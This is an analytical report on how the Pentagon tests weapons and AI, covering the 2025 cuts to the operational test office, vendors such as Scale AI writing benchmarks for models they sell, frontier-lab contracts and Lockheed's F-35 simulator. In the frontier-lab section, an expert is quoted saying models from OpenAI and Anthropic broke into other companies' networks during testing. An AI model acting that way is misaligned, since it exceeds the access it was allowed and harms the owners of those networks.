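The middle-tier pathway is the best-documented gap. Congress created it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2016, and the U.S. Code reserves it for projects that should take two to five years. Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA* reports that the 2025 act made it and a separate pathway for software part of permanent law.

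Middle-tier programmes fall outside the operational test office's formal mandate, according to Military Times, although the office can choose to oversee them. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only about one in seven. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that the services could use the middle-tier pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire testing. They were describing a risk rather than a known case, and their own office had just lost most of its staff. But a manager who fears a bad test result has an incentive to choose a route with fewer tests.

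The software pathway is for products that change often. Under the Pentagon's 2020 instruction, programmes on this pathway do not count as major even if they cost enough to qualify. Section 4171 requires a test before a weapon goes into full production, but software has no production line, and a team that releases a new version every month cannot stage a mock battle for each one. That is a good reason to test software on a different timetable, but it has no bearing on whether the seller should help set the criteria.

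The military buys some AI as existing software, without a development programme. Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025) notes that the Army planned to buy up to $10 billion of software from Palantir. Such an agreement can combine many separate purchases, so even a very large sum does not necessarily create a major programme. The procurement conflict-of-interest rules still apply if the Army uses an ordinary contract.

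Conflict-of-interest rules do not automatically apply to other transaction agreements, which are common for AI prototypes and exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon can include conflict-of-interest terms in such an agreement, but has to negotiate them with the company. A rival's protest is also less likely to be heard, because the Government Accountability Office generally considers only whether the agency was entitled to use this type of agreement. OpenAI's $200 million deal of June 2025 to develop prototypes for the Pentagon was an other transaction agreement.

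One product can involve both an other transaction agreement, which is a form of contract, and the middle tier, which is a way of running a programme. A prototype bought through such an agreement may grow into a major programme. Section 4171 would then apply to its operational test, but the company and its first customers might already have been using the same metrics for years.

### The 2025 cuts to the operational test office

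On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office that examines the test plans of major programmes. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilian posts, 15 military staff and one senior executive. It also required officials to end the office's contractor support within seven days, though the office could ask to restore it after 60 days.

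In his memorandum, Hegseth cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. He argued that these functions slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, and promised that the change would save more than $300 million a year. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, the Pentagon said the change would return the office to its "statutory intent as an oversight body" and give the services more power. Hegseth made the general argument in a speech that November, quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

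This argument has some merit. The services have their own test agencies, so some work may well have been duplicated, and troops who wait for a better weapon have to fight with the old one. But the services also want their weapons to succeed, which is why Congress created a separate test office. Senator Warren's office (2026) wrote to Hegseth on behalf of members of both armed services committees, complaining that by May 2026 the Pentagon had neither justified the cuts nor supplied the analysis of their effects that Congress had demanded.

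GAO published its audit of the reorganisation in June 2026. Its figures for authorised civilian posts are:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
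| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the audit also gives a starting figure of 126 posts, of which 106 were filled. The table may leave out units that the reorganisation abolished. Military Times reports that one of these units dealt with strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The office's civilian posts fell to 30 within weeks, a loss of about 66 per cent from a starting figure of 89, or about 76 per cent from 126. The later rise to 45 suggests that the Pentagon found 30 too few.

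Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and Military Times names electronic warfare as a particular gap. Because contractor support ended, the office went about two months without access to test data that the Institute for Defense Analyses manages. Staff also had fewer secure rooms for work on classified programmes. The office lost its senior executive deputies, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals when dealing with the services. Action officers without supervisory rank took over as deputies in addition to their existing work.

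GAO concluded that these losses made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. Much of the evidence comes from staff who were there during the cuts, and the audit did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a fault. One would be hard to find so soon, particularly if the people who would have documented the fault had left.

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173, after four years in which it had held between 237 and 266. The staff cuts do not explain all of the drop. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged, the Pentagon had cancelled others, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Senator Warren's office sent Hegseth a letter asking whether defence industry representatives had helped to choose which programmes came off the list, but the letter contains no evidence that they had.

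All of the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the same letter. Those reports let outsiders compare a company's claims with the office's assessment.

### New testing law since the cuts

Congress has defended the Pentagon's test office while allowing lighter testing. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and to fund support from federally funded research centres. In January 2026 lawmakers added a statement of support to a defence spending bill, praising the office's value in preventing "catastrophic failure". The statement was not legally binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026).

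The fiscal 2026 act also created an alternative test and evaluation pathway for new capabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. An earlier Senate version, summarised in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*, would have covered programmes on the software pathway and any others the defense secretary designated. This would have let the Pentagon decide which weapons could bypass the usual testing process.

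Existing practice needed reform. In December 2025 GAO found that Pentagon policies for major and middle-tier programmes largely did not call for leading practices such as involving testers early. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to Senator Warren's office. A faster pathway could bring testers in sooner and have them test each new version, but it could also mean less testing. In October 2025, while Congress was still considering the bill, the Stimson Center warned that proposed changes would weaken the Pentagon's ability to check contractors' claims. The defence industry broadly supported those changes. Companies can therefore influence evaluation norms by lobbying to change the law, without changing any particular test themselves.

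The next authorisation bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was not yet law when its final text appeared on 8 December 2026. It includes sections on the test office's deputy directors, the availability of the office's annual reports and the alternative pathway. Another section provides for regional test hubs and a repository of test resources. The House Armed Services Committee described an earlier version in which the repository would list for-profit facilities alongside government, university and non-profit ones, so that the services could use them to test weapons.

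## Who writes the tests for the AI models the Pentagon buys?

A test score depends on the test as well as on the product. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of vehicles in clear weather and 60 per cent in snow, and every test image contains the same number of vehicles. If 90 per cent of the images show clear weather and the rest show snow, the detector finds 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent of the vehicles. If only half show clear weather, it finds 77.5 per cent. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, it passes the first test and fails the second. It passes only if at least six in seven images show clear weather.

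The mix can also change which product wins. Suppose a rival finds 88 per cent of vehicles in clear weather and 80 per cent in snow:

| How the test counts | Detector | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 90% clear images | 91.5% | 87.2% |
| Average, 50% clear images | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Result in the worst weather | 60.0% | 80.0% |

The right mix of weather conditions for a test depends on where the army expects to fight. Testing mostly in clear weather makes sense for an army preparing for a desert war, but not for one that defends northern Norway. But a company that knows its product struggles in snow has a reason to recommend testing mostly in clear weather.

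Choosing a different metric, such as the result in the worst weather, makes the rival win whatever the mix of images. None of these figures includes false alarms, which could reverse the order again. The choice of baseline also matters, because a detector that finds 60 per cent of the vehicles in snow looks useful if analysts working alone find half of them, but worse than the analysts if they find three-quarters. Lowering the pass mark to 75 per cent would let the detector pass with either mix of images.

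A developer that has seen the test data can raise its score without improving the product. Suppose the developer trained its detector on half the snow images in the evenly split test, and the detector now finds every vehicle in them. The detector's score in snow rises from 60 to 80 per cent, and its overall score from 77.5 to 87.5 per cent. If the developer had trained it on all the snow images, it would score 97.5 per cent overall and pass easily, but it might still find only 60 per cent of vehicles in snow scenes it wasn't trained on.

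This can happen without cheating, because AI companies train models on text from the web, which may include published test questions. Such leaks have made scores on common benchmarks harder to trust, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares training data and tests models, responded with rankings based on questions it keeps private.

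Testers have even more to decide when they evaluate large language models, which write text in reply to a written request (a prompt). The answer depends on the prompt's wording and on "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, 2025). An agency that buys a finished model may get only one chance to test it before accepting it. Without access to the training data, the agency can't check directly whether that data included the test questions.

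### An agreement with 79 testers

In January 2022 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), a predecessor of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, approved 79 companies to sell AI testing under a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement that lets government offices order from pre-approved vendors. Of these companies, 35 were large businesses and 44 were small, and each award could be worth up to $15 million. JAIC expected the agreement to "establish evaluation criteria, performance metrics, T&E standards, and best practices" (T&E is test and evaluation), so the vendors could help write evaluation standards as well as apply them.

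The services on offer cover most of the choices in the invented example. CDAO's flyer *Test and Evaluation Services* lists preparing datasets, planning tests, testing algorithms and even operational testing. It describes the services as independent, and also says the agreement gives AI technologies "a competitive edge through rigorous government validation". That is an odd benefit to advertise, because a product might fail the tests.

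Many of the approved testers also sell technology to the military. Sweetspot's *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement* lists a Boeing subsidiary, arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and L3Harris, and software companies such as IBM, DataRobot and Scale AI. Booz Allen Hamilton, also on the list, won a five-year, $800 million order in May 2020 to deliver AI products for military operations to the JAIC, according to GSA (2020), the government's central purchasing agency. For about three years, Booz Allen supplied AI to the same office that had approved it as a tester.

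Approval does not mean that a company has tested its own product. The procurement rules on biased ground rules and impaired objectivity should prevent companies from doing so, and with 79 vendors the Pentagon could often find one with no stake in the result. This is easier with small specialist firms than with large arms makers, which are more likely to have an interest in how a rival's system scores.

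The lists of approved vendors do not show who tested what. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073 Blanket Purchase Agreement*, last updated in April 2025, lists a ceiling of $249 million and no orders for Scale AI, which could receive them until January 2027. The Pentagon decided not to admit new vendors in fiscal 2025, according to Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*. The pool therefore still dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few people in the Pentagon were thinking about how to test chatbots.

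### Scale AI as tester and seller

Scale AI is the clearest public example of a company that both sells military AI and writes tests for it. In May 2023 it made a deal with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps and put Donovan, its language-model product, on a classified network, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Scale AI*. In February 2024 the CDAO gave Scale a one-year contract to work out how the Pentagon should test language models.

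According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating*, Scale planned to have people from the Defense Department help write questions paired with good answers for testing language models. Several layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as one would expect from a person in the military. Scale chose this method because a language model may give five answers to the same question that are all broadly accurate but differ in meaning, so testers can't simply compare its answers with the truth, as they can when software sorts pictures of cats and dogs.

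The company would then run existing models on these "holdout datasets" and record in model cards where each one worked best. Officials wanted to automate as much of this as possible, so they would have a rough idea of a new model's strengths as soon as it arrived. Later, officials wanted models to alert the CDAO when they went beyond the subjects they had been tested on.

Military staff wrote and reviewed answers, which gave the government some control over the content. But Scale AI announced that it would build the benchmarks into its own commercial testing platform. It also named OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere among the organisations that trusted it, and the Pentagon might want to test models from any of them with the benchmarks.

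Scale can also profit from the weaknesses it finds in testing, because training data is one of its main products. Its public-sector page offers custom evaluation sets that enable "precise improvements via new training data". This incentive could make Scale a strict tester of other companies' models, but it has less reason to be strict with its own.

Neither Scale nor the CDAO appears to have published the benchmarks, any scores or an account of what the company delivered under the 2024 contract. In December 2024, ten months after the announcement, the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* still listed "limited test and evaluation techniques" as a technical problem of generative AI. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, written by a policy fellow, treats Scale's work as a pilot and criticises the Pentagon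 for lacking standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, makes a similar complaint. Its researchers searched a large repository of research papers and found that only about 2 per cent of studies that benchmark language models concerned defence, and most of those covered cyberattacks and biosecurity. Its paper *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* credits the CDAO with detailed testing guidance but says it lacks a working collection of benchmarks for military tasks. If Scale did finish its benchmarks, the Pentagon has either kept them to itself or not made them a common standard. The Pentagon has a good reason to keep the questions secret, but publishing a description of the tasks and the scoring rules would reveal much less.

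Scale's sales to the military grew quickly after that contract:

| Date | Agreement | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Thunderforge, AI for planning military operations | Undisclosed |
| August 2025 | Research and development for the Army | $99.5 million |
| September 2025 | Donovan, other software and data services, through the CDAO | Up to $100 million |
| May 2026 | Expansion of the September agreement | Up to $500 million |

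Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) calls the project the Pentagon's flagship programme for using AI in military planning and operations. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, chose Scale to lead it, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The software will help headquarters staff in the Pacific and Europe draft plans, and will run wargames of alternative courses of action. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that Scale and Microsoft both supply language models for it. MeriTalk reports that Thunderforge also includes Scale's expertise in testing generative AI. Suppliers normally test their own software during development, but officials would need evidence from another source before relying on the plans.

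The Army received 11 bids for the research contract that Scale won, according to Jamison (2025). The September 2025 agreement, an other transaction agreement covering networks up to the highest levels of secrecy (Collins, 2025), involves less competition once it is in place. In *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026), Scale's own head of defence explains that any part of the Pentagon can use the agreement to order any Scale product without a new competition, and that the CDAO pays some of the cost. The products include Donovan and a platform to "fine-tune, test, evaluate, and deploy" generative models. A military unit could therefore buy Scale's AI and check it with Scale's testing tools, under an agreement with the office that writes the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI. The standard conflict-of-interest rules do not automatically apply to such an agreement,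 and Harris does not mention any negotiated substitute.

Scale has another interest through its investors, which include Meta, itself a maker of AI models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Scale also has a stake in its own products and commercial ties to several model makers, including Meta.

This is a serious conflict of interest, but there is no public evidence that Scale distorted a score. It is unclear whether Donovan was ever evaluated on the tests Scale wrote for the CDAO. If it was, the questions were not strictly held-out data, because the company that wrote them had also developed Donovan. Scale may have kept its test writers apart from its product team, but separating them would not remove the company's interest in the result. To show that the benchmarks favoured Donovan, an outsider would need scores for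 Donovan and its rivals on both Scale's tests and tests written by someone else.

In a proposal for a national framework for evaluating AI, Scale AI argues for outside testing, complaining that the government "depends too heavily on frontier model builders" to assess their own systems. Scale has an obvious interest in this argument because it sells evaluations, but the argument is sound. Scale is a more independent judge of a model from OpenAI or Google than the model's developer is. However, Scale develops Donovan and Thunderforge, so the same objection would apply if it evaluated them.

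### A benchmark without right answers

Scale built a foreign policy benchmark with CSIS and has published its method, but not most of its questions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) examines what language models would advise governments to do in a crisis. Three of its authors are from CSIS and four are from Scale.

Scale had postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students write and review 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void, calling it unequal, and the disputed area contains important natural resources. The model can advise the country either to accept the border or to send in troops and then negotiate. The researchers put different pairs of countries, such as India and Pakistan or France and Germany, into each scenario to produce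 66,473 questions. At least two people other than the writer checked each scenario for wording that might push a model towards one answer.

Some scenarios produced more than 1,500 questions, but most produced fewer than 100. Jensen and colleagues therefore calculated how often a model chose each answer within a scenario, then averaged across scenarios so that each counted equally. Averaging across all the questions could have let a few scenarios with many possible country pairs dominate the result.

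The study covered seven models, all now old. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B recommended force most often, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the more cautious. The models often gave the United States and Britain more aggressive advice than they gave China and Russia. The differences between models were statistically significant only on escalation.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is an example of test design changing a result. When the questions offered only force or no force, Gemini advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time. When the questions also offered a threat of force, Gemini mostly chose the threat and no longer looked unusually aggressive. The two-answer test used 100 scenarios and the three-answer test used 51, so the extra answer may not explain the whole change. The paper's abstract lists Gemini among the significantly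 more escalatory models without mentioning this difference, so an official who read only the abstract could easily rule Gemini out.

Other choices were just as important. Jensen and colleagues classed cyberattacks as a middle option, below the use of force, because research on escalation suggested they belong there. A test writer who counted them as force could have made some models look more aggressive. In the alliance scenarios, one of the two answers was always "balancing", which means building up one's strength or joining allies against a possible threat. The researchers acknowledge that this partly explains why every model appeared to favour balancing.

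These questions have no answer key, and Jensen and colleagues repeatedly say they are measuring tendencies, not correctness. That is a reasonable aim for research. But if the Pentagon wanted to use the benchmark to choose a model, somebody would have to decide how often a good adviser recommends war. Neither Scale nor CSIS has the authority to make that political judgement for the government.

The results give little reason to think Scale rigged the benchmark for its partners. It had named Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, and their models ended up at opposite ends of the ranking. Meta, which has since invested in Scale, came out badly. The paper's practical advice is closer to Scale's commercial interests. Jensen and colleagues warn against using off-the-shelf models for important security decisions and recommend tests and further training for each use, both of which Scale sells. But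 the advice follows naturally from the results, and a researcher with nothing to sell might well have given it.

Outsiders cannot fully check the questions, because the team withheld the complete dataset to keep it out of future training data. This protects the test against other developers but not against Scale, whose staff wrote the questions. Scale also supplies language models for Thunderforge, a planning tool it announced in the same month that the team announced the benchmark. Advice on escalation could matter a great deal in such a tool.

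In *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy*, CSIS urges the administration to have NIST, the federal standards institute, include foreign-policy benchmarks in its evaluations. CSIS has also proposed a "Defense Benchmarking Suite", to be built with universities, non-profits, government and industry, and cites its work with Scale as a promising example. Under this proposal, companies that sell AI would help agree on the criteria. CSIS also wants several groups to produce competing benchmarks, which would make it harder for one company's choices to become the standard. But a benchmark that begins as voluntary research might become an official norm without being subject to the procurement rules on conflicts of interest.

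Keeping sellers out of test writing would not make the tests neutral. In a memorandum quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for purchases. He associated a lack of objectivity with diversity policies and "social ideology". A critic quoted there agreed that military AI needs to be accurate, but asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends which targets to attack first. The CDAO does not appear to have published the benchmarks. Whoever writes them will have to turn Hegseth's complaint into test questions, much as Scale's doctoral students had to turn theories of international relations into multiple-choice answers.

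### What the frontier laboratories agreed to do

The makers of the most capable AI models advise the Pentagon as well as sell to it. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published by The Intercept in September 2026, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the outlet. The documents cover agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept dates all four agreements to July 2025, though OpenAI's award had become public the month before.

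The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat. They also took on work that had little to do with delivering software:

- They would help to inform the CDAO's strategy on advanced AI and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting it.
- They would hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about the dangers of their future models.
- They would give briefings on how well their models performed and take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Google would also lead several seminars on responsible use of AI.
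- They could receive sensitive information, including "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", briefings on missions and threats, and plans for future adoption.

The contracts justify the risk forecasts on the grounds that the laboratories have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and know what is coming next. The Pentagon hopes their help will keep it from being surprised by new models. This argument is strong but limited. Only the developer and those it lets in can study a model before release, and the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask what the next one might do. The arrangement also fits the Pentagon's general policy. CDAO described its approach as "commercial-first" when it announced the awards, and Task Force Lima had recommended relying on commercial expertise and reserving the Pentagon's own research for military tasks that companies could not handle.

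Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to relying on such forecasts. She told the Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and that it is a "subversion of democratic processes" when they decide questions of life and death. She said the laboratories had so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and tended to emphasise risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether the two developers were fit to help build safeguards. She wants independent experts to assess the risks instead.

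Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest. A company can give its customer a reason to buy more by forecasting an arms race, and it has a reason to play down any serious fault it expects in its next model. Her claim that the forecasts are skewed is harder to check, because the Intercept does not report what the companies told the Pentagon in these exercises. Forecasting a model's risks is also different from deciding that they are acceptable, and nothing in the terms the Intercept quotes lets a laboratory approve its own model. But busy officials with few independent results may treat the company's forecast as the assessment.

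Short timelines may make this more likely. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop, in an interview that the AI Now Institute has partly republished, that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the four contracts seemed to allow. The laboratories' forecasts cannot replace the work of the operational test office, and Khlaaf saw the cuts to that office as a sign that the Pentagon wanted to adopt AI faster and with less testing.

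OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told the Intercept that the company's tools support "legitimate national security work" and refuse uses that cross its published red lines. He said its agreement prohibited using its tools for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. In the statement the Intercept quotes, he did not respond to the argument that OpenAI should not assess the risks of its own models. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment.

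The clause on benchmark datasets matters most for test scores. The Pentagon has good reason to share some of these datasets, because a laboratory that has never seen a military logistics problem may build a model that solves such problems badly. Sample questions would show the laboratory what users need, and the contracts refer to repeated refinement of models for military tasks. But if the Pentagon then used the same questions to decide whether the model was good enough, the score would partly reflect practice on the test, as with the hypothetical detector and its snow images. The government could avoid this problem by keeping a second set of questions that it never shares.

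The Intercept reports no case of a laboratory receiving such datasets, training a model on them or taking an official test that contained them, and it reports no distorted scores. The Pentagon heavily redacted many of the documents, including descriptions of work it later added to the contracts, so the lack of examples is weak evidence either way.

Another possible measure of a model is how often it refuses a user's request. Two of the documents indicated that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to minimise refusals. Both parties told the Intercept that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. The request would have reversed a common measure of safety, because a refusal can count as a success when a company tests whether its model resists misuse. A military user with an urgent and lawful task would see the same refusal as a failure.

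OpenAI's role grew in February 2026, when it agreed to put its technology on classified networks. Shortly afterwards, a dispute over permitted uses led the Pentagon to ban Anthropic. Under the amended contract, OpenAI's engineers can work inside military commands to help staff install and use the system. If such a system became part of a major weapons programme, the exception for support staff in section 4171 might let those engineers take part in its operational test. The Pentagon redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released so far on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

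## What happens when the seller also supplies the simulator?

A benchmark contains a fixed set of questions, but a simulator also calculates the consequences of each answer. If an AI pilot turns left, for example, the simulator calculates whether the enemy's radar can still detect the aircraft and whether a missile hits it. The company that supplies the simulator can therefore affect a test result even if somebody else picks the scenarios, the metric and the pass mark.

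Testers have good reasons to use simulators. Real trials are expensive, and some are too dangerous, such as firing live missiles at a piloted aircraft. A simulator can repeat a rare event, such as a sensor failing just as an enemy appears, a thousand times. Army test officials told GAO that by simulating their vehicle ranges they could run far more trials than on real ground, and in weather the range did not have that day. Simulators also help protect secrets, because an aircraft that uses its best jammers over an open range may reveal them to anyone listening.

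Live tests are also limited in scale. In *Joint Simulation Environment*, a Navy presentation about the simulator for testing the F-35 fighter, Smith (2018) argued that testers could no longer fly a few aircraft against a few others and extrapolate to a whole theatre of war. AI systems need even more trials because their failures are harder to predict. For a major weapon, simulated trials can supplement but not replace the field test that US law requires.

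### How officials decide to trust a simulator

Verification checks whether the simulator's code matches its design, for instance whether it includes the specified equation for haze. Validation checks whether the results match the real world closely enough for the intended use. A simulator that correctly codes the wrong equation passes verification but fails validation. Accreditation for a stated purpose normally follows both checks.

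To validate a simulated camera, engineers might fly the real one towards parked trucks in haze and record the distance at which the trucks become visible. They then recreate the flights in the simulator. If the real camera picks up a truck at 4 kilometres and the simulated one at 5.2, the simulator exaggerates the range by 30 per cent. The engineers adjust the simulated haze until the distances agree, then check the new setting against other flights, because it may fit only the few used for the adjustment.

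An error of 30 per cent may be harmless in a simulator that teaches crews which buttons to press, but it would ruin a test in which a camera has to find trucks at 5 kilometres. Accrediting a simulator for one purpose therefore gives little assurance that it suits another, and officials need to set the tolerable error before they see how the simulator compares with reality.

Even diligent testers cannot fully validate a simulator for the battles where they most want one, because validation requires field data and they cannot stage those battles in the field. They can check the radar, the missile and the aircraft's handling separately, and then a few small engagements that combine them. For a large battle, they have to assume that the parts interact as the simulator calculates.

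### An error that training and testing share

Developers train many AI systems in simulators as well as testing them there. Suppose a company uses its simulator to train an AI to tell missile launchers from decoys by their heat. The simulator models a launcher's engine as staying visibly hot for an hour after the launcher parks, when it actually cools in 15 minutes. The AI learns to classify cold launchers as decoys.

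The company then tests the AI on new simulated scenes, in which launchers have been parked for up to an hour. In the simulation all of them are still hot, and the AI finds 95 per cent. In the field, if parking times are spread evenly over the hour, only a quarter of the launchers are hot. If the AI finds 95 per cent of those and, say, 10 per cent of the cold ones, it finds about 31 per cent overall (0.25 × 95 + 0.75 × 10).

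Keeping the test scenes secret would not have exposed this error. The scenes were new to the AI, but they were based on the same false assumption about engines as the training scenes. More simulated trials would only have made the testers more confident in the wrong number. An AI that learns by trial and error can make the problem worse by discovering tactics that work only because of a mistake in the simulator.

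A second simulator, whose builders had measured engine heat themselves, would produce a much lower score. The disagreement would show that at least one simulator was wrong, but not which. Somebody would have to point a thermal camera at a parked launcher to find out. The second simulator would be much less useful if its builders had bought their heat model from the first company.

All of this can happen with an honest seller, and a government simulator used for both jobs would have the same flaw. But a seller has less reason to look for simulator errors that raise its product's score, and it may treat the simulator's inner workings as a trade secret, which would prevent outsiders from looking for those errors.

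### Lockheed's simulator for its own fighter

The best public record of a seller supplying the simulator for its own test comes from Lockheed Martin's F-35, though the aircraft is not an AI product in the modern sense. The Pentagon planned to have pilots in simulated cockpits, running the aircraft's own combat software, fight enemies too numerous or too advanced to reproduce on a range. In 2011 the F-35 programme office considered a plan for a government-built simulator but gave the job to Lockheed instead. The office also intended to use Lockheed's simulator, the Verification Simulation (VSim), to check whether the company had met its contract.

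Lockheed never finished VSim to the standard required for the operational test. By late 2015 the programme had collected less than a tenth of the planned comparisons between VSim and flight tests, and most of those showed significant differences. The simulated sensors were often unstable. Marine pilots flew VSim that October, but testers could not use the results to assess the F-35 because the simulator had not been accredited. The operational test office blamed poor management by both Lockheed and the programme office, which had received an extra $250 million for the work.

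In September 2015, after Lockheed sharply raised its price for finishing VSim, the programme office transferred the work to a government team under Naval Air Systems Command. The team would build a new simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, at a naval air station in Maryland. The operational test office accepted that VSim had failed but objected to the new plan. It predicted that the government team could not rebuild the simulated battlefield in time, and said the promised savings were not credible because the Pentagon would still have to pay Lockheed to connect its aircraft model.

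The operational test office (DOT&E) was right about the schedule. Its fiscal 2021 assessment, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, reports that the programme office expected to finish in 2017, but that the date slipped by nearly a year for every year that passed. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* records that the programme office determined in August 2020 that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities. Experts from three university-run research organisations reviewed the effort in 2021 and concluded that it needed more money and people. The last open-air trial took place that June, leaving only the simulated ones.

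Lockheed was already building more than 125 aircraft a year when GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) reported that simulator delays were still holding up the tests required before full-rate production. The Pentagon was buying a weapon in quantity before it had the test results, as the Army had done with the Sergeant York.

The 64 simulated trials finally took place in September 2023. The F-35s defended against aircraft in 11 of them and against cruise missiles in 22, and in the other 31 they attacked enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences. The programme's executive committee had accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September. DOT&E's fiscal 2023 assessment, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, reports 65 unresolved deficiencies at that point, some of them in the model of the F-35 itself. The operational test office examined how the testers would work around these and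 judged that the trials would be adequate. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

### The part that Lockheed kept

The government took over most of the simulator, but Lockheed still supplies "F-35 In-A-Box", a digital model of the aircraft that includes its radar, other sensors, electronic warfare equipment, weapons and the software that combines what the sensors detect. According to Smith, this was the only part in 2018 whose design and configuration the government did not directly control. US intelligence centres supplied most of the models of enemy aircraft and missiles.

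This split removes part of the conflict of interest, because Lockheed does not decide how good the enemy's missiles are. But it does supply the model that determines how far away the F-35 detects them. If the simulated radar were better than the real one, the F-35 would win simulated fights it might lose in reality. The main protection is comparing the model with flight-test data, which is why the shortage of such data in 2015 was so serious.

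Lockheed and the government also fought over nine software products from VSim. Lockheed said it had developed them entirely at its own expense, which would allow it to restrict their use. In 2019 the Defense Contract Audit Agency ruled that it had not, and Lockheed appealed to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, according to Defense Daily. The Pentagon had wanted "government purpose rights", under which it could give the software to other companies for government work. Lockheed refused, and the two sides negotiated a special licence that limits how the government can use, change or share the products.

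It is unclear how much the dispute delayed the simulator. The Pentagon told Defense Daily in 2022 that testing did not depend on the nine products. Aviation Week's *Dispute Not Stalling F-35 Testing System, Lockheed Martin Says* reports that the dispute had held up development, but that Lockheed denied it was causing further delay. The case had been about who paid for the software, but Defense Daily later reported that by December 2022 the Navy was making a different argument. DOT&E named licensing problems with F-35 In-A-Box as one cause of delay in updating the simulator for the aircraft's next upgrades.

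The latest complaint from the operational test office, DOT&E, is about those updates. Whenever Lockheed changes the aircraft's software, testers need a matching aircraft model, which they then have to validate again. DOT&E wants a model for every upgrade. Its *F-35 Lightning II*, the assessment for fiscal 2025, says that the programme had contracted for only one more model after a release due the following year, and calls this "unacceptable". The programme office replied, in effect, that it would order more when its upgrade plan was firmer.

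Engineers began installing the next model in August 2024, and the programme does not expect accreditation until fiscal 2027. Meanwhile, the corresponding aircraft software went through at least 13 versions instead of the planned three. If a company retrained an AI model every month, such a simulator would be out of date almost at once.

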